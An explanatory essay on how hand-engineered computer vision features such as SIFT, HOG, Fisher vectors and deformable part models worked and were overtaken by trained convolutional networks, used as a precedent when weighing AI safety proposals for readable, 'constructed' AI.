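# What the fall of hand-engineered computer vision teaches about constructed AI

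## What are hand-engineered vision, learned vision and constructed AI?

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph contains and where they are. Until 2012, the best programs for recognising objects relied on measurements that people had designed. The best known, SIFT and HOG, summarise the edges in a patch of an image. Within about three years, neural networks that learn their own measurements from example photographs had replaced them. Some AI safety researchers now propose to build advanced AI in something like the older way, from parts that people can read or prove things about, because they doubt that anyone can inspect a large trained network well enough to rule out dangerous behaviour. Computer vision is an awkward precedent for this proposal because trained networks publicly outperformed designed parts.

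### From pixels to a decision

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Usually 0 is black and 255 is white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue, so a colour photograph 200 pixels wide and 200 high contains 120,000 numbers (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021, *Dive into Deep Learning*). As Li and Krishna (2022) point out in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, to a computer those numbers represent only colour and illumination. The hard part is getting from the numbers to a word like "dog" or "banana".

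Image classification is the task of deciding what kinds of object a photograph contains. Object detection also requires finding each object and drawing a box around it.

Suppose someone wants a program that tells bicycles from cars. Comparing a new photograph with a stored one, pixel by pixel, works badly. If the bicycle moves twenty pixels to the left, most of the pixel values around it change, and a black car can look more like a black bicycle than like a silver car when compared this way. So the programmer uses the pixels to compute numbers that vary less with position and color. One number might measure how much of the picture consists of thin lines, since bicycles have spokes and tubes. Another might measure how much of it is smooth, painted surface. These numbers are called features. The program computes them from an image and passes them to a later stage that makes the decision. A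 feature is hand-engineered if a person wrote its formula.

The later stage is the classifier. A very simple one multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × (thin lines) + w₂ × (smooth surface)

A score near 1 means "bicycle" and a score near 0 means "car". The programmer collects labeled photographs and runs a procedure that adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels. This is called training, and it means nobody has to guess the weights.

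The usual procedure is gradient descent. Suppose both weights start at 0.5 and the first photograph shows a bicycle whose features are 0.6 for thin lines and 0.2 for smooth surface. The score is 0.4, the target is 1, and the squared error is 0.36. The procedure then calculates a slope for each weight, which is how fast the error would change if that weight rose a little. The slopes are −0.72 for the first weight and −0.24 for the second, so raising either would reduce the error, and raising the first would reduce it more. The procedure moves each weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.572 and 0.524, the score rises to 0.448, and the squared error falls to about 0.30. The procedure then repeats this with the next photograph. Photographs of cars, which show big smooth panels and have a target of 0, push the second weight down. After many thousands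 of steps, the weights settle.

Hand-engineered vision did involve learning, but only at the end. The typical system was a pipeline, a series of separately designed stages in which each passes its output to the next. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, researchers collected a dataset, cleaned it up using what they knew of optics and geometry, ran it through a standard feature extractor such as SIFT, and trained a classifier on the output. The feature formulas stayed fixed throughout. If the thin-line formula misses spokes in dim light, training can make the classifier pay less attention to that feature, but a person has to notice the problem and write a better formula.

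### Letting training set the features

The networks that replaced hand-engineered vision use an operation called convolution, which slides a small set of weights, called a kernel, across an image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the results. For example, sliding the weights −1 and 1 one pixel at a time along a row with the values 10, 10, 10, 200, 200 gives 0, 0, 190, 0. The output is zero where neighboring pixels are equal and large where dark meets light, so this kernel is an edge detector.

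Designers of hand-engineered features routinely chose kernel values themselves, such as −1 and 1 to find edges. A convolutional network performs the same operation, but its kernels start with random values, which training adjusts. Each layer applies many two-dimensional kernels, and the second layer's kernels run over the outputs of the first. Early layers might come to respond to edges, and later ones to arcs or whole wheels. Because each kernel passes over the entire picture, one that responds to a wheel on the left also responds to a wheel on the right.

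An early example is LeNet, which Yann LeCun developed at AT&T Bell Labs in the 1990s to read handwritten digits. It has two convolutional layers with five-by-five kernels. The first layer produces six kinds of output and the second produces sixteen. After each layer, a pooling step shrinks the grid by averaging neighbouring values. Three fully connected layers then combine the results into ten scores, one per digit. Zhang and colleagues report an error rate below 1% per digit, and banks adapted LeNet to process deposits at cash machines.

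End-to-end training adjusts all the stages of such a network together. It measures the error of the final answer, uses the chain rule of calculus to work out a slope for every weight in every layer, and then adjusts all the weights at once. In the bicycle example, a wrong answer in dim light now changes the kernels that failed to pick up the spokes, as well as the weights in later layers.

People still design much of a convolutional network, including the number of layers and the size of the kernels, but they no longer write the formula for the features. They also lose the explanation that came with the formula. The designer of the thin-line feature can say what it measures and why, but with a learned feature someone has to work that out afterwards, and may not be able to.

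### Two benchmarks and how they keep score

Most of the evidence about the changeover comes from two public competitions. The older one, PASCAL VOC, ran every year from 2005 to 2012. It began with four classes of object, including bicycles and cars. By 2007 it had twenty classes and 9,963 photographs containing 24,640 labelled objects, according to Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*. The organisers took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, because people who post there are not thinking about object recognition and so do not carefully centre and light every object. In 2005 the organisers released the test answers, and some teams tried many settings on the test set and reported only the best result, so the organisers later kept the answers secret.

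The full ImageNet collection held 14,197,122 photographs in 21,841 categories by August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The project hired about fifty thousand people through Amazon's crowdsourcing service to check and label them. The annual competition ran from 2010 to 2017 and used a subset of 1,000 categories. In 2012 the subset had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (for tuning a system before the test) and 100,000 test images. It was roughly 66 times larger than that year's PASCAL VOC, which had 21,738 images. It also divided dogs into 120 breeds, while PASCAL put them all in one class.

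The standard ImageNet score is top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among the system's five best guesses. Imagine a test of four photographs:

- The label is "mountain bike", and that is the system's first guess.
- The label is "sports car", which comes third, after "convertible" and "racing car".
- A mountain bike leans against a minivan. The label is "minivan", and the system guesses "mountain bike" first and "minivan" second.
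- The label is "tandem", and none of the five guesses matches.

One miss in four gives a top-5 error of 25%. If only the first guess counted, the error would be 75%. In symbols, with N images and d equal to 0 when guess j on image i matches the label and 1 when it does not:

error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

The third photograph shows why the organisers were so lenient. They had more than a million images and could label only one object in each, and they did not want a system to lose points for naming another object in the picture. Russakovsky and colleagues also tried one measure that counted only the first guess and another that penalised wild mistakes more than near misses. All three measures ranked the competitors in the same order.

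Detection needs a more elaborate score because a detector can fail in more ways. PASCAL counts a predicted box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than 50% of the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square, a prediction 20 pixels too far to the right scores 67% and passes, while one 40 pixels off scores 43% and fails. A second box on the same object counts as an error, according to *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective on the competition by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues.

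The detector also gives each box a confidence, so one can rank the boxes from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Suppose the test photographs contain two bicycles and the detector returns three boxes.

| Confidence | Box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
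| 0.9 | Correct, first bicycle | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | Wrong, first bicycle again | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | Correct, second bicycle | 2/3 | 2/2 |

Average precision is the average height of the precision curve as recall goes from 0 to 1, using at each recall level the best precision available at that level or higher. That precision is 1 for the first half of the recall range and 2/3 for the second half, so the average precision for bicycles is 83.3%. (Until 2009 PASCAL sampled the curve at only eleven points, which would give 84.8% here, so scores from before and after the change are not quite comparable.) If the same detector finds one of two cars, with no false alarms, its average precision for cars is 50%. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean over the classes, in this case 66.7%.

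Scores from PASCAL's last year show how much harder detection was than classification. In Everingham and colleagues' retrospective, the best average precision for deciding whether a photograph contained an object was 84.2% for bicycles and 86.8% for cars. The best average precision for locating the object was 54.5% for bicycles and 49.3% for cars.

### Constructed AI

Constructed AI is AI whose working parts are designed and written to be readable, instead of being found by training one large network. Segerie and Gédéon (2024) suggest in *Constructability* that language models could write the code, with each change reviewed. A related term, safe by construction, describes a system that has some safety property because of how it was built, not merely because it passed its tests.

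That second situation is normal today. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes current practice as "searching for, but failing to find, dangerous model behavior". Such a search can miss problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

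*Search versus design*, an essay on two ways of engineering things, gives the example of someone who needs to sort lists of whole numbers, where a single mistake would kill people. They could write a program or train a network. A suitable program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place among those already sorted. A reader can check that if the sorted part was in order before an insertion, it is still in order afterwards. A single number is trivially in order, so a list of any length must be in order at the end.

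The network can be trained on unlimited data with known right answers. Even if it passes every test, the tests only cover lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, and the results don't establish what it does beyond those limits. To trust the network, one would have to take it apart and work out what each piece does, which would more or less amount to writing the program.

But being readable is different from being safe by construction. A person can read a program and miss a bug. A proof covers only what people put into it. The guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind hold relative to a mathematical model of the world, so they don't cover anything the model leaves out.

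The essay acknowledges that sorting is also an easy case for a written program, because computer scientists already know how to do it. Its counterexample is telling cats from dogs. Nobody knew how to write a program that could do this, but training produces one. This is an old problem in computer vision, and here the failure of hand-engineered vision begins to count against constructed AI.

### Why vision is a fair test, and how far it goes

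The question is whether constructed AI would face the same competition that hand-engineered vision faced, and whether anything could change the outcome. Its proponents disagree about how worried to be. Dalrymple and colleagues think AI with guarantees could plausibly stay competitive with AI without them. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which also favours the approach, says such systems would more realistically need extra time or resources.

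Vision is a reasonable place to look for evidence. The engineered systems were strong, built over years by people who knew their subject. The benchmarks were public and the test answers were hidden, so nobody has to rely on the winners' account. The switch to learned vision was also quick. A convolutional network won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and Russakovsky and colleagues note that the vast majority of the next year's entries used such networks. The same sort of researchers changed their minds while working on the same data, which makes it less likely that something else had shifted in the meantime.

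The defeat of hand-engineered vision is still one case, and people remember it because the outcome was so lopsided. Other fields may have gone differently. Segerie and Gédéon point out that the chess program Stockfish played at a superhuman level without deep learning until 2020. The vision competitions also scored only accuracy, so an entry got no credit for being readable or for coming with a proof, the two things that constructed AI is supposed to offer. A single defeat on those terms can show that expertise and a long head start were not enough to protect the designed systems, but it cannot establish a law about designed and trained systems. Each of the reasons the designed systems lost can be checked against the newer proposals.

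## How did the hand-engineered systems work?

SIFT, HOG and the systems built on them start from the same measurement. At each pixel, a program subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right neighbour, and the brightness of the neighbour above from that of the neighbour below. The two differences form an arrow called the gradient, which points towards the brighter side and is long where brightness changes sharply, as at the rim of a wheel. Designers used gradients partly because some changes in lighting don't affect them. If a lamp adds 30 to every pixel, the differences stay the same. Most of the design work went into summarising the gradients of a patch so that other irrelevant changes, such as moving the camera a step closer to a bicycle, would also have little effect on the summary.

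### SIFT

SIFT, short for Scale Invariant Feature Transform, is a way of finding the same physical spots in two pictures of an object, such as a bicycle, when the photographer has moved closer and tilted the camera between shots. David Lowe, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, first published it in 1999 and described an improved version in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (2004).

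The program begins by choosing spots worth describing, which Lowe calls keypoints. It makes a series of copies of the image, each blurrier than the last, and subtracts neighbouring copies from each other:

D(x, y, σ) = L(x, y, kσ) − L(x, y, σ)

Here L(x, y, σ) is the brightness at position (x, y) after a blur of width σ, and k is the fixed ratio between one blur and the next. The difference D has a peak or a dip in the middle of any spot about as wide as the blur, such as a bright reflector on a dark frame. A pixel becomes a candidate if its D is higher than that of all 26 neighbours, or lower than that of all 26. Eight neighbours surround it in the same difference image, and the other eighteen are in the difference images for the next smaller and next larger blur.

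SIFT handles changes in distance by comparing results across different amounts of blur. If the reflector looks twice as wide in the second photograph, its peak appears at twice the blur width, so the program measures a patch twice as wide around it.

Many candidates are unreliable. Some have so little contrast that noise could have produced them. Others lie on a straight edge, where nothing fixes their position along it. In one small photograph, 233 pixels by 189, the program found 832 candidates. It dropped 103 for low contrast and 193 for lying on edges, which left 536.

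Next, the program gives each keypoint a direction. It sorts the gradients around the keypoint by direction into 36 bins of ten degrees each, adds each gradient's length to its bin, and uses the bin with the highest total as the keypoint's orientation. It measures all later angles relative to that orientation, so rotating the image doesn't change them. If another peak reaches 80% of the highest, which happens at about 15% of points, the program creates a second keypoint at the same place with that peak's orientation.

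The program then computes the feature itself, which Lowe calls a descriptor. It samples gradients on a 16×16 grid around the keypoint and divides the grid into 4×4 squares. For each square it makes a histogram of gradient directions with eight bins, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers in all. A gradient can shift by up to four samples and still land in the same histogram, so a slight change of viewpoint has little effect on the descriptor. Lowe took this idea from a model of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge at a given angle anywhere within a small region. Edelman, Intrator and Poggio had tested such a model on computer-generated objects turned by 20 degrees. Matching gradients at exact positions recognised 35% of the objects, and allowing for shifts raised this to 94%.

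Finally, the program rescales the 128 numbers so that their squares add up to 1. Doubling the contrast of a photograph doubles every gradient, and the rescaling cancels that out. The program then lowers any number above 0.2 to 0.2 and rescales again, because glare can make a few gradients very large without changing their directions much.

Each step handles a nuisance that a person had identified and could explain, such as distance, tilt, lighting or a small distortion. Lowe chose the numerical settings by experiment. He used 32 photographs of outdoor scenes, faces, aerial views and industrial subjects, then rotated, rescaled, stretched and brightened them by computer and added noise. Because the changes were artificial, he knew where every keypoint should reappear. Three blur levels for each doubling of σ gave the most repeatable keypoints. More levels produced more keypoints, but these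 were less stable on average. On a hard matching test, a descriptor with a 4×4 grid and eight directions did better than smaller ones, while larger ones began to do worse because they were more sensitive to distortion. The speed of computers at the time also limited some settings. For example, keypoints kept getting more repeatable as the initial blur increased, but Lowe stopped at 1.6 pixels.

Lowe's own recognition program worked by matching keypoints, without a trained classifier. It stored the keypoints of reference photographs, say of a toy train, and compared each keypoint in a new photograph with all of them. It accepted the closest match only if its distance was at most 0.8 times that of the closest keypoint from any other object. In Lowe's tests, this rule removed 90% of false matches and fewer than 5% of correct ones. Each remaining match implied a position, size and angle for the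 train. When at least three matches agreed on these, the program fitted the geometry more carefully and decided whether the train was there.

Matching three stored spots finds a particular train even when other things hide much of it. This doesn't work for bicycles in general, because their shapes vary too much for the spots to line up. To recognise a category, people needed to combine features like these with training.

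### HOG

*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) introduced HOG, a feature for finding people in photographs. HOG measures gradients everywhere on a regular grid instead of at keypoints. The standard version takes a window 64 pixels wide and 128 high, roughly the proportions of a standing person, and divides it into eight columns and sixteen rows of 8×8-pixel cells. Each cell gets a histogram of gradient directions with nine bins of 20 degrees.

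Nine bins of 20 degrees cover only half a circle, because opposite directions share a bin. A dark coat against a pale wall therefore gives the same histogram as a pale coat against a dark wall. In this way, the designers built in their knowledge that the colour of clothes doesn't help distinguish people from other things.

In this worked example, one cell straddles the edge of a coat, so its four right-hand columns are brighter than its four left-hand columns by 96. Brightness also increases by 14 per row towards the bottom, and the pixels just outside the cell continue the same pattern.

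- In the two columns next to the edge, the horizontal difference is 96. The vertical difference is 28, because the pixels above and below are two rows apart. The gradient has length √(96² + 28²) = 100 and an angle of about 16 degrees. There are 16 such pixels, and together they add 1,600 to the bin for 0 to 20 degrees.
- In the other 48 pixels, the horizontal difference is 0 and the vertical difference is 28. These gradients point straight down, at 90 degrees, and add 48 × 28 = 1,344 to the bin for 80 to 100 degrees.

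The histogram is (1600, 0, 0, 0, 1344, 0, 0, 0, 0). A real program also splits each pixel's contribution among the nearest cells, so that the histograms don't change abruptly when the person moves by one pixel.

These numbers still depend on the exposure, so the program groups cells into blocks of 2×2 and divides the 36 numbers in each block by the length of the vector they form. Suppose the other three cells in the block contain only the gradual shading, so each has 64 × 28 = 1,792 in the bin for 80 to 100 degrees. The length is √(1,600² + 1,344² + 3 × 1,792²), or about 3,742, and the value for the coat edge becomes 1,600/3,742 = 0.43. If the photographer halves the exposure, both numbers in that fraction halve and the result is still 0.43.

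Blocks overlap. A block can take seven positions across the window and fifteen down it, so the window has 105 blocks of 36 numbers each, or 3,780 numbers in all. A cell in the interior belongs to four blocks and appears four times, each time divided by a different length. This repetition helps because a cell beside a deep shadow usually has some blocks that leave the shadow out. Dalal and Triggs varied each stage of the calculation and concluded that a detector needs fine gradients, fine direction bins, fairly coarse cells and careful normalisation in overlapping blocks.

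The last stage is a trained classifier, which multiplies each of the 3,780 numbers by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard training procedure, uses labelled windows with and without people to set the weights, aiming to make the gap between the two groups' scores as wide as possible. To search a photograph, the program applies the same weights at every position, then shrinks the picture and repeats the search to find people who are closer to the camera.

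Training set the weights, but each weight belongs to a known place in the window and a known edge direction, so the detector is fairly easy to inspect. Someone can draw the positive weights as short strokes and see which edges raise the score.

### Turning many patches into one list

A photograph might yield 2,000 SIFT descriptors or only 300, depending on how much detail it contains, but an ordinary classifier needs a list of fixed length. In *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints* (2004), Csurka, Dance and colleagues borrowed a solution from programs that sort documents by topic, which count how often each word occurs and ignore their order.

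Photographs have no ready-made words, so Csurka and colleagues made some by clustering. Their 1,776 photographs of faces, buildings, trees, cars, phones, bikes and books gave about 640,000 descriptors, and they ran k-means on samples of these. K-means starts with k arbitrary centres, assigns every descriptor to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its descriptors, and repeats until little changes. Each final centre is a "visual word". To describe a new photograph, the program matches each descriptor to the nearest word and counts the matches. With 1,000 words, every photograph becomes 1,000 counts, however many descriptors it had.

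Csurka and colleagues tried several vocabulary sizes and chose 1,000 words, because going up to 2,500 reduced the errors only slightly and took longer. K-means can produce different centres depending on where it starts, so they ran it ten times for each size and kept the run that led to the fewest classification errors. They trained classifiers on the word counts, including a set of SVMs, one for each category. An image was assigned to the category whose SVM gave the highest score.

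Here learning has moved into the middle of the pipeline. Lowe designed the formula for the descriptor, but the system learned the visual words from data. Csurka and colleagues wanted only a vocabulary that helped the classifier, and they note that the words do not necessarily correspond to things like "eyes" or "car wheels". One can look at the patches assigned to a word and guess what they have in common, but even in this early system, a learned part might not have a sensible name.

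Counting also discards position. If someone cut a photograph into large squares and shuffled them, most of the counts would stay the same. In *Beyond Bags of Features* (2006), Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce restored some of the layout with what they called a spatial pyramid. Their program counts words in the whole picture, then separately in each quarter and each sixteenth. That makes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 regions, so a vocabulary of 200 words gives 4,200 numbers.

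To compare two photographs, the program takes the smaller of the two counts for each word in each region and adds these up. It gives the sixteenths a weight of 1/2 and the two coarser levels 1/4 each, because a match in a small region is better evidence of a similar layout. Suppose a word occurs twice in each photograph. In the first, both occurrences are in the top left corner. In the second, one is in that corner and the other is at the bottom right. The overlap is 2 for the whole picture, 1 for the quarters and 1 for the sixteenths:

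similarity = ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.25

If both positions had matched, it would have been 2.

Lazebnik and colleagues also tried dividing the picture into 64 regions, which did not help because too few words fell into each. They used SIFT differently from Lowe, dropping the keypoints and computing a descriptor every eight pixels for patches of a fixed size. Another group had found that this worked better for scenes, presumably because sky, calm water and road surfaces have few distinctive spots but still help to identify a beach or a highway.

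That choice gives up the adjustment for distance that Lowe had worked hard to build. Every invariance discards information, because a feature that stays the same when something changes cannot be used to detect that change. Csurka and colleagues had instead chosen a keypoint detector that corrects for a tilted surface as well as distance, although they warned that the benefits were "not clear cut". Two years later, Lazebnik and colleagues cited a large comparison suggesting that this extra invariance usually did not help. The designers could say what each invariance was for, but they had to run experiments to find out whether it was useful.

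Fisher vectors, the most elaborate method in this family, keep more than the counts. The designers first fit a probability model, usually a mixture of Gaussians (a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds), to descriptors from many photographs. *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification* (Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink, 2010) describes the feature for a new photograph as a derivative with respect to the model. It records how one would have to move and stretch each cloud to fit that photograph better.

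For example, a single cloud might have its centre at 10 and a standard deviation of 2, with descriptors that are each one number. One photograph has descriptors of 11, 12 and 13, and another has 7, 8 and 9. A bag of words records three matches for each photograph, whereas the Fisher vector records the average signed distance from the centre in standard deviations, which is +1 for the first and −1 for the second. The Fisher vector also includes a number for whether the descriptors are more or less spread out than the cloud. With 256 clouds and descriptors of 64 numbers, it has 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers for each photograph.

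Fisher vectors needed more than the original idea to work well. In *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large Scale Image Classification*, Perronnin, Sanchez and Mensink (2010) acknowledged that the richer description had not yet proved better than counting words. They changed some details and raised the average precision on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 47.9% to 58.3%. Lecture slides from INRIA, a French research institute, list normalisation as the most important detail. In this step, the program replaces each number with the square root of its magnitude, keeping the sign, and then rescales the whole list to unit length. The slides also recommend decorrelating the SIFT numbers first and computing separate Fisher vectors for eight regions of the picture. These steps are not hard to program, but someone had to think of each one and test it.

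### Deformable part models

A HOG template is rigid, so if a cyclist lifts the front wheel, the wheel's edges move into cells where the template has the wrong weights. Deformable part models let pieces of the template move but penalize the movement. Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan introduced theirs in *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model* (2008), and Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues published a fuller version in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* (2010).

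Each model has a root filter, which is a coarse HOG template for the whole object, much like Dalal and Triggs's detector. It also has several part filters, which are smaller templates that the program applies at twice the resolution. For a face, the root filter might capture the outline and the part filters the eyes, nose and mouth. Each part has an anchor, its ideal position relative to the root, and the score falls as the part moves away from it:

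score = root response + Σ (part response − deformation cost) + b

A response is the sum of a filter's weights multiplied by the HOG numbers underneath them, and b is a constant. If a part is dx cells to the side of its anchor and dy cells below it, its deformation cost is

d₁·dx + d₂·dy + d₃·dx² + d₄·dy²

The cost behaves like the tension in a spring. The four coefficients d₁ to d₄ set the spring's stiffness and resting position.

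Take a bicycle model with two parts, which happen to cover the wheels. The coefficients are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, the root filter's response is 2.0 and b is −2.5. The program tries many positions for each part, including these:

| Part | Position | Response | Cost | Response − cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear wheel | At its anchor | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Rear wheel | Three cells down | 1.2 | 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 | 0.3 |
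| Front wheel | At its anchor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Front wheel | Two cells up | 1.5 | 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 | 1.1 |

The rear wheel stays at its anchor and the front wheel moves up, for a score of 2.0 + 0.8 + 1.1 − 2.5 = 1.4. If both wheels stayed at their anchors, the score would be 0.8. Once the root is in place, the best position for one part does not depend on where the others are, so the program can choose each separately. A mathematical shortcut finds the best part positions for every possible root position at once, in time proportional to the number of positions instead of its square.

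Springs can't turn a side view into a front view, so the 2010 system trained two models for each class and used whichever scored higher. For bicycles, one model came to cover side views and the other front views.

Training these models is difficult because the labels give only a box around each object and don't mark its parts. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, argue that marking the parts would take a long time and that the right choice of parts is often unclear, as with a sofa. Instead, they treat the positions of the parts as hidden, or latent, and infer them during training, a method they call a latent SVM.

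Let β be all the weights of the model in one long list, z a choice of positions, and Φ(x, z) the corresponding measurements from image window x. The score of a window is that of its best arrangement:

f(x) = max over z of β · Φ(x, z)

Training looks for the β that minimises

½‖β‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is 1 for a window that contains the object and −1 for background. The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets how much mistakes matter by comparison. A bicycle that scores 1.4 adds no error because it is safely above 1. One that scores 0.3 adds 0.7, and a piece of background that scores 0.3 adds 1.3.

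The total is hard to minimise directly because the positions are hidden, so the procedure alternates between two steps. First it keeps the weights fixed and finds the best-scoring arrangement for each labelled object. Then it keeps those arrangements fixed and retrains the weights. Neither step can increase the total.

The procedure fixes the arrangements only for labelled objects. For a real bicycle, only one arrangement has to score high, and leaving the choice open can give the error several separate low points where training could get stuck. Fixing the arrangement removes them. In a background window, every arrangement should score low, so the error depends on the highest-scoring one and has no false low points as the weights change. Each retraining step therefore has a single best answer.

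The procedure can still settle on a bad model if it starts from a poor arrangement, so Felzenszwalb and colleagues designed the starting point carefully. They sorted the training boxes into groups by shape, from tall to wide, and trained a root filter for each group. A simple rule then placed six rectangular parts (eight in the 2013 account) over the areas where the root filter had its strongest positive weights. Nobody told the program that bicycles have wheels, and the parts it used need not match the real parts of a bicycle.

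The background photographs also contain far too many windows to train on all of them, since a single photograph can supply about 100,000. The program trains on a small sample, searches the background photographs for windows that the current model gets wrong or nearly wrong, adds those to the sample and trains again. Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that, when the arrangements in the labelled objects are held fixed, this reaches the same weights as training on everything at once.

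The designers kept some control over what training could do. The 2008 model allowed negative coefficients, so a part could score higher by moving away from the centre of its range. In 2010, the designers required the coefficients of the two squared terms to be at least 0.01, which keeps every spring pulling inwards. They also required each model as a whole to be symmetrical from left to right, so a part on one side of the centre line had a mirror image on the other. This roughly halved the number of weights to learn. But according to the 2013 account, people were easier to detect once the model could face left or right, so the symmetry the designers had imposed turned out to be a hindrance.

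### How much was already learned

The HOG person detector best fits the usual description of these systems as fixed features followed by a trained classifier. Lowe's recogniser had no trained classifier, and several later systems had trained intermediate stages as well as a trained classifier at the end.

| System | Main values that came from training |
|---|---|
| Lowe's SIFT recogniser | None, though it stored keypoints from reference photographs |
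| HOG person detector | 3,780 weights and a threshold |
| Visual words, with 1,000 words | 128,000 coordinates for the centres, plus a classifier for each category |
| Fisher vectors, with 256 clouds and 64-number descriptors | About 33,000 values for the clouds, plus 32,768 weights for each category |
| Deformable part model | All filter weights, the spring coefficients and the constant b |

These counts make the systems look more learned than they were, because a few design choices limited everything after them. All the trained filters in a part model work on gradients that a fixed formula has added up over cells of eight pixels. If two objects differ only in what the formula discards, no setting of the weights can separate them. In their 2013 account, Felzenszwalb and colleagues call HOG "highly engineered local features" and list it among the differences between their system and earlier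 part models.

People did use data to improve the formulas, but slowly. Lowe changed one or two settings at a time and read the best values off a graph. In 2010, Felzenszwalb and colleagues used data to work out a simpler formula for HOG, which described each cell with 36 numbers. They collected a large number of these descriptions and ran principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the few combinations of numbers that account for most of the variation. Eleven combinations did as well as the original 36 numbers. The researchers noticed that each combination depended almost entirely on either the direction of the edges or the choice of block, so they wrote a new formula by hand, with nine sums for direction and four for overall edge strength. These 13 numbers did just as well, took much less time to compute than the eleven combinations and had an obvious meaning. Adding 18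 more, which distinguish light-to-dark edges from dark-to-light ones, improved the results for most classes.

These pipelines were not trained end to end. Each trained stage had its own goal. For visual words, k-means places centres close to descriptors without using the labels. Csurka and colleagues used the labels only afterwards, to choose between finished vocabularies. The part model was trained in three separate rounds. The first learned the filters, the second learned to predict the object's box from the positions of the parts, and the third learned to adjust the scores using the other objects detected in the picture. For instance, a car is less plausible if there seems to be a sofa next to it. A mistake in the third round changed only that round's weights.

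Researchers knew that features could be learned too. In 2004, Lowe suggested future research on learning features suited to particular categories of object. *Deep Fisher Kernels*, by Sydorov, Sakurada and Lampert, later trained the clouds of a Fisher vector together with the classifier, so that classification errors could move the clouds. It still used the fixed SIFT formula to compute the underlying features.

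## Why did hand-engineered vision stall, and how was it overtaken?

Hand-engineered detectors improved quickly for several years and then plateaued. *Object Recognition* (Kovashka, 2018) lists the best mean average precision in each year's PASCAL VOC detection contest and the methods used to achieve it.

| Year | Best mAP | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 17% | Deformable part model |
| 2008 | 23% | Part model, HOG and visual words |
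| 2009 | 28% | Part model and a trained mix of several kinds of feature |
| 2010 | 37% | Extended part model |
| 2011 | 41% | Extended part model, mixed features and selective search |
| 2012 | 41% | The same three |

Selective search is a hand-designed procedure that groups similar neighbouring pixels into regions likely to contain an object, so that a program can use more computation on each region. The last few winners mostly combined existing methods. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, describe the gains of 2010 to 2012 as small and attribute them to ensembles and "minor variants of successful methods".

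The yearly scores are only roughly comparable because both the formula for average precision and the photographs changed. Everingham and colleagues explain that the organisers released entirely new photographs each year until 2008 and added to the existing ones from 2009. But the number of detection images did not grow between 2011 and 2012, so the levelling-off in scores between those years is probably real.

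Researchers disagreed about why hand-engineered vision stalled. Some blamed the features, while others blamed the learning algorithms or a shortage of training data. Three sets of experiments tested these explanations.

### More data for the same detectors

PASCAL's training sets had grown along with the scores, so data might have explained much of the improvement. *Do We Need More Training Data?* (Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues, 2015) tested this by collecting about ten times as much. For 11 of the 20 classes, the researchers downloaded photographs from Flickr and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing service, to draw the boxes. This raised the number of labelled objects from 6,167 to 81,075, and of bicycles from 614 to 7,401. They copied PASCAL's procedure closely, and a person shown pairs of horse boxes, one from each collection, preferred the new one 51% of the time.

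Their basic detector was a set of rigid HOG templates. The program sorted the training images of a class into as many as 16 groups, such as front and side views of buses. It trained one template for each group and gave each window the score of its best-matching template.

In the first results, more data sometimes made the detector worse. One cause was C, the constant that sets how heavily mistakes are penalized in SVM training. Doubling the number of objects roughly doubles the total penalty, so a value of C that suits 100 faces makes the detector fit 900 faces too closely. Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a new value of C for each amount of data, which they say most ready-made detectors did not do.

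The other cause was mixed data. Even on the full set of training images, a template trained only on frontal faces made 470 errors, while one trained on faces from every angle made 900. Yet the training formula gave the frontal template a worse value, 3.48 against 1.29, where lower is better. A profile can score very badly on a frontal template, and the penalty for a bad score has no upper limit. Training therefore adjusts the template to fit the profiles, which makes it less accurate on the easier faces.

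With both problems under control, more data no longer hurt performance, but performance levelled off at about ten templates and about 100 examples per template. Scores still rose slowly, with each tenfold increase in data bringing about the same small gain. Zhu and colleagues extrapolated the steepest curve, which was for motorbikes, and calculated that the detector would need a trillion examples to reach an average precision of 95%.

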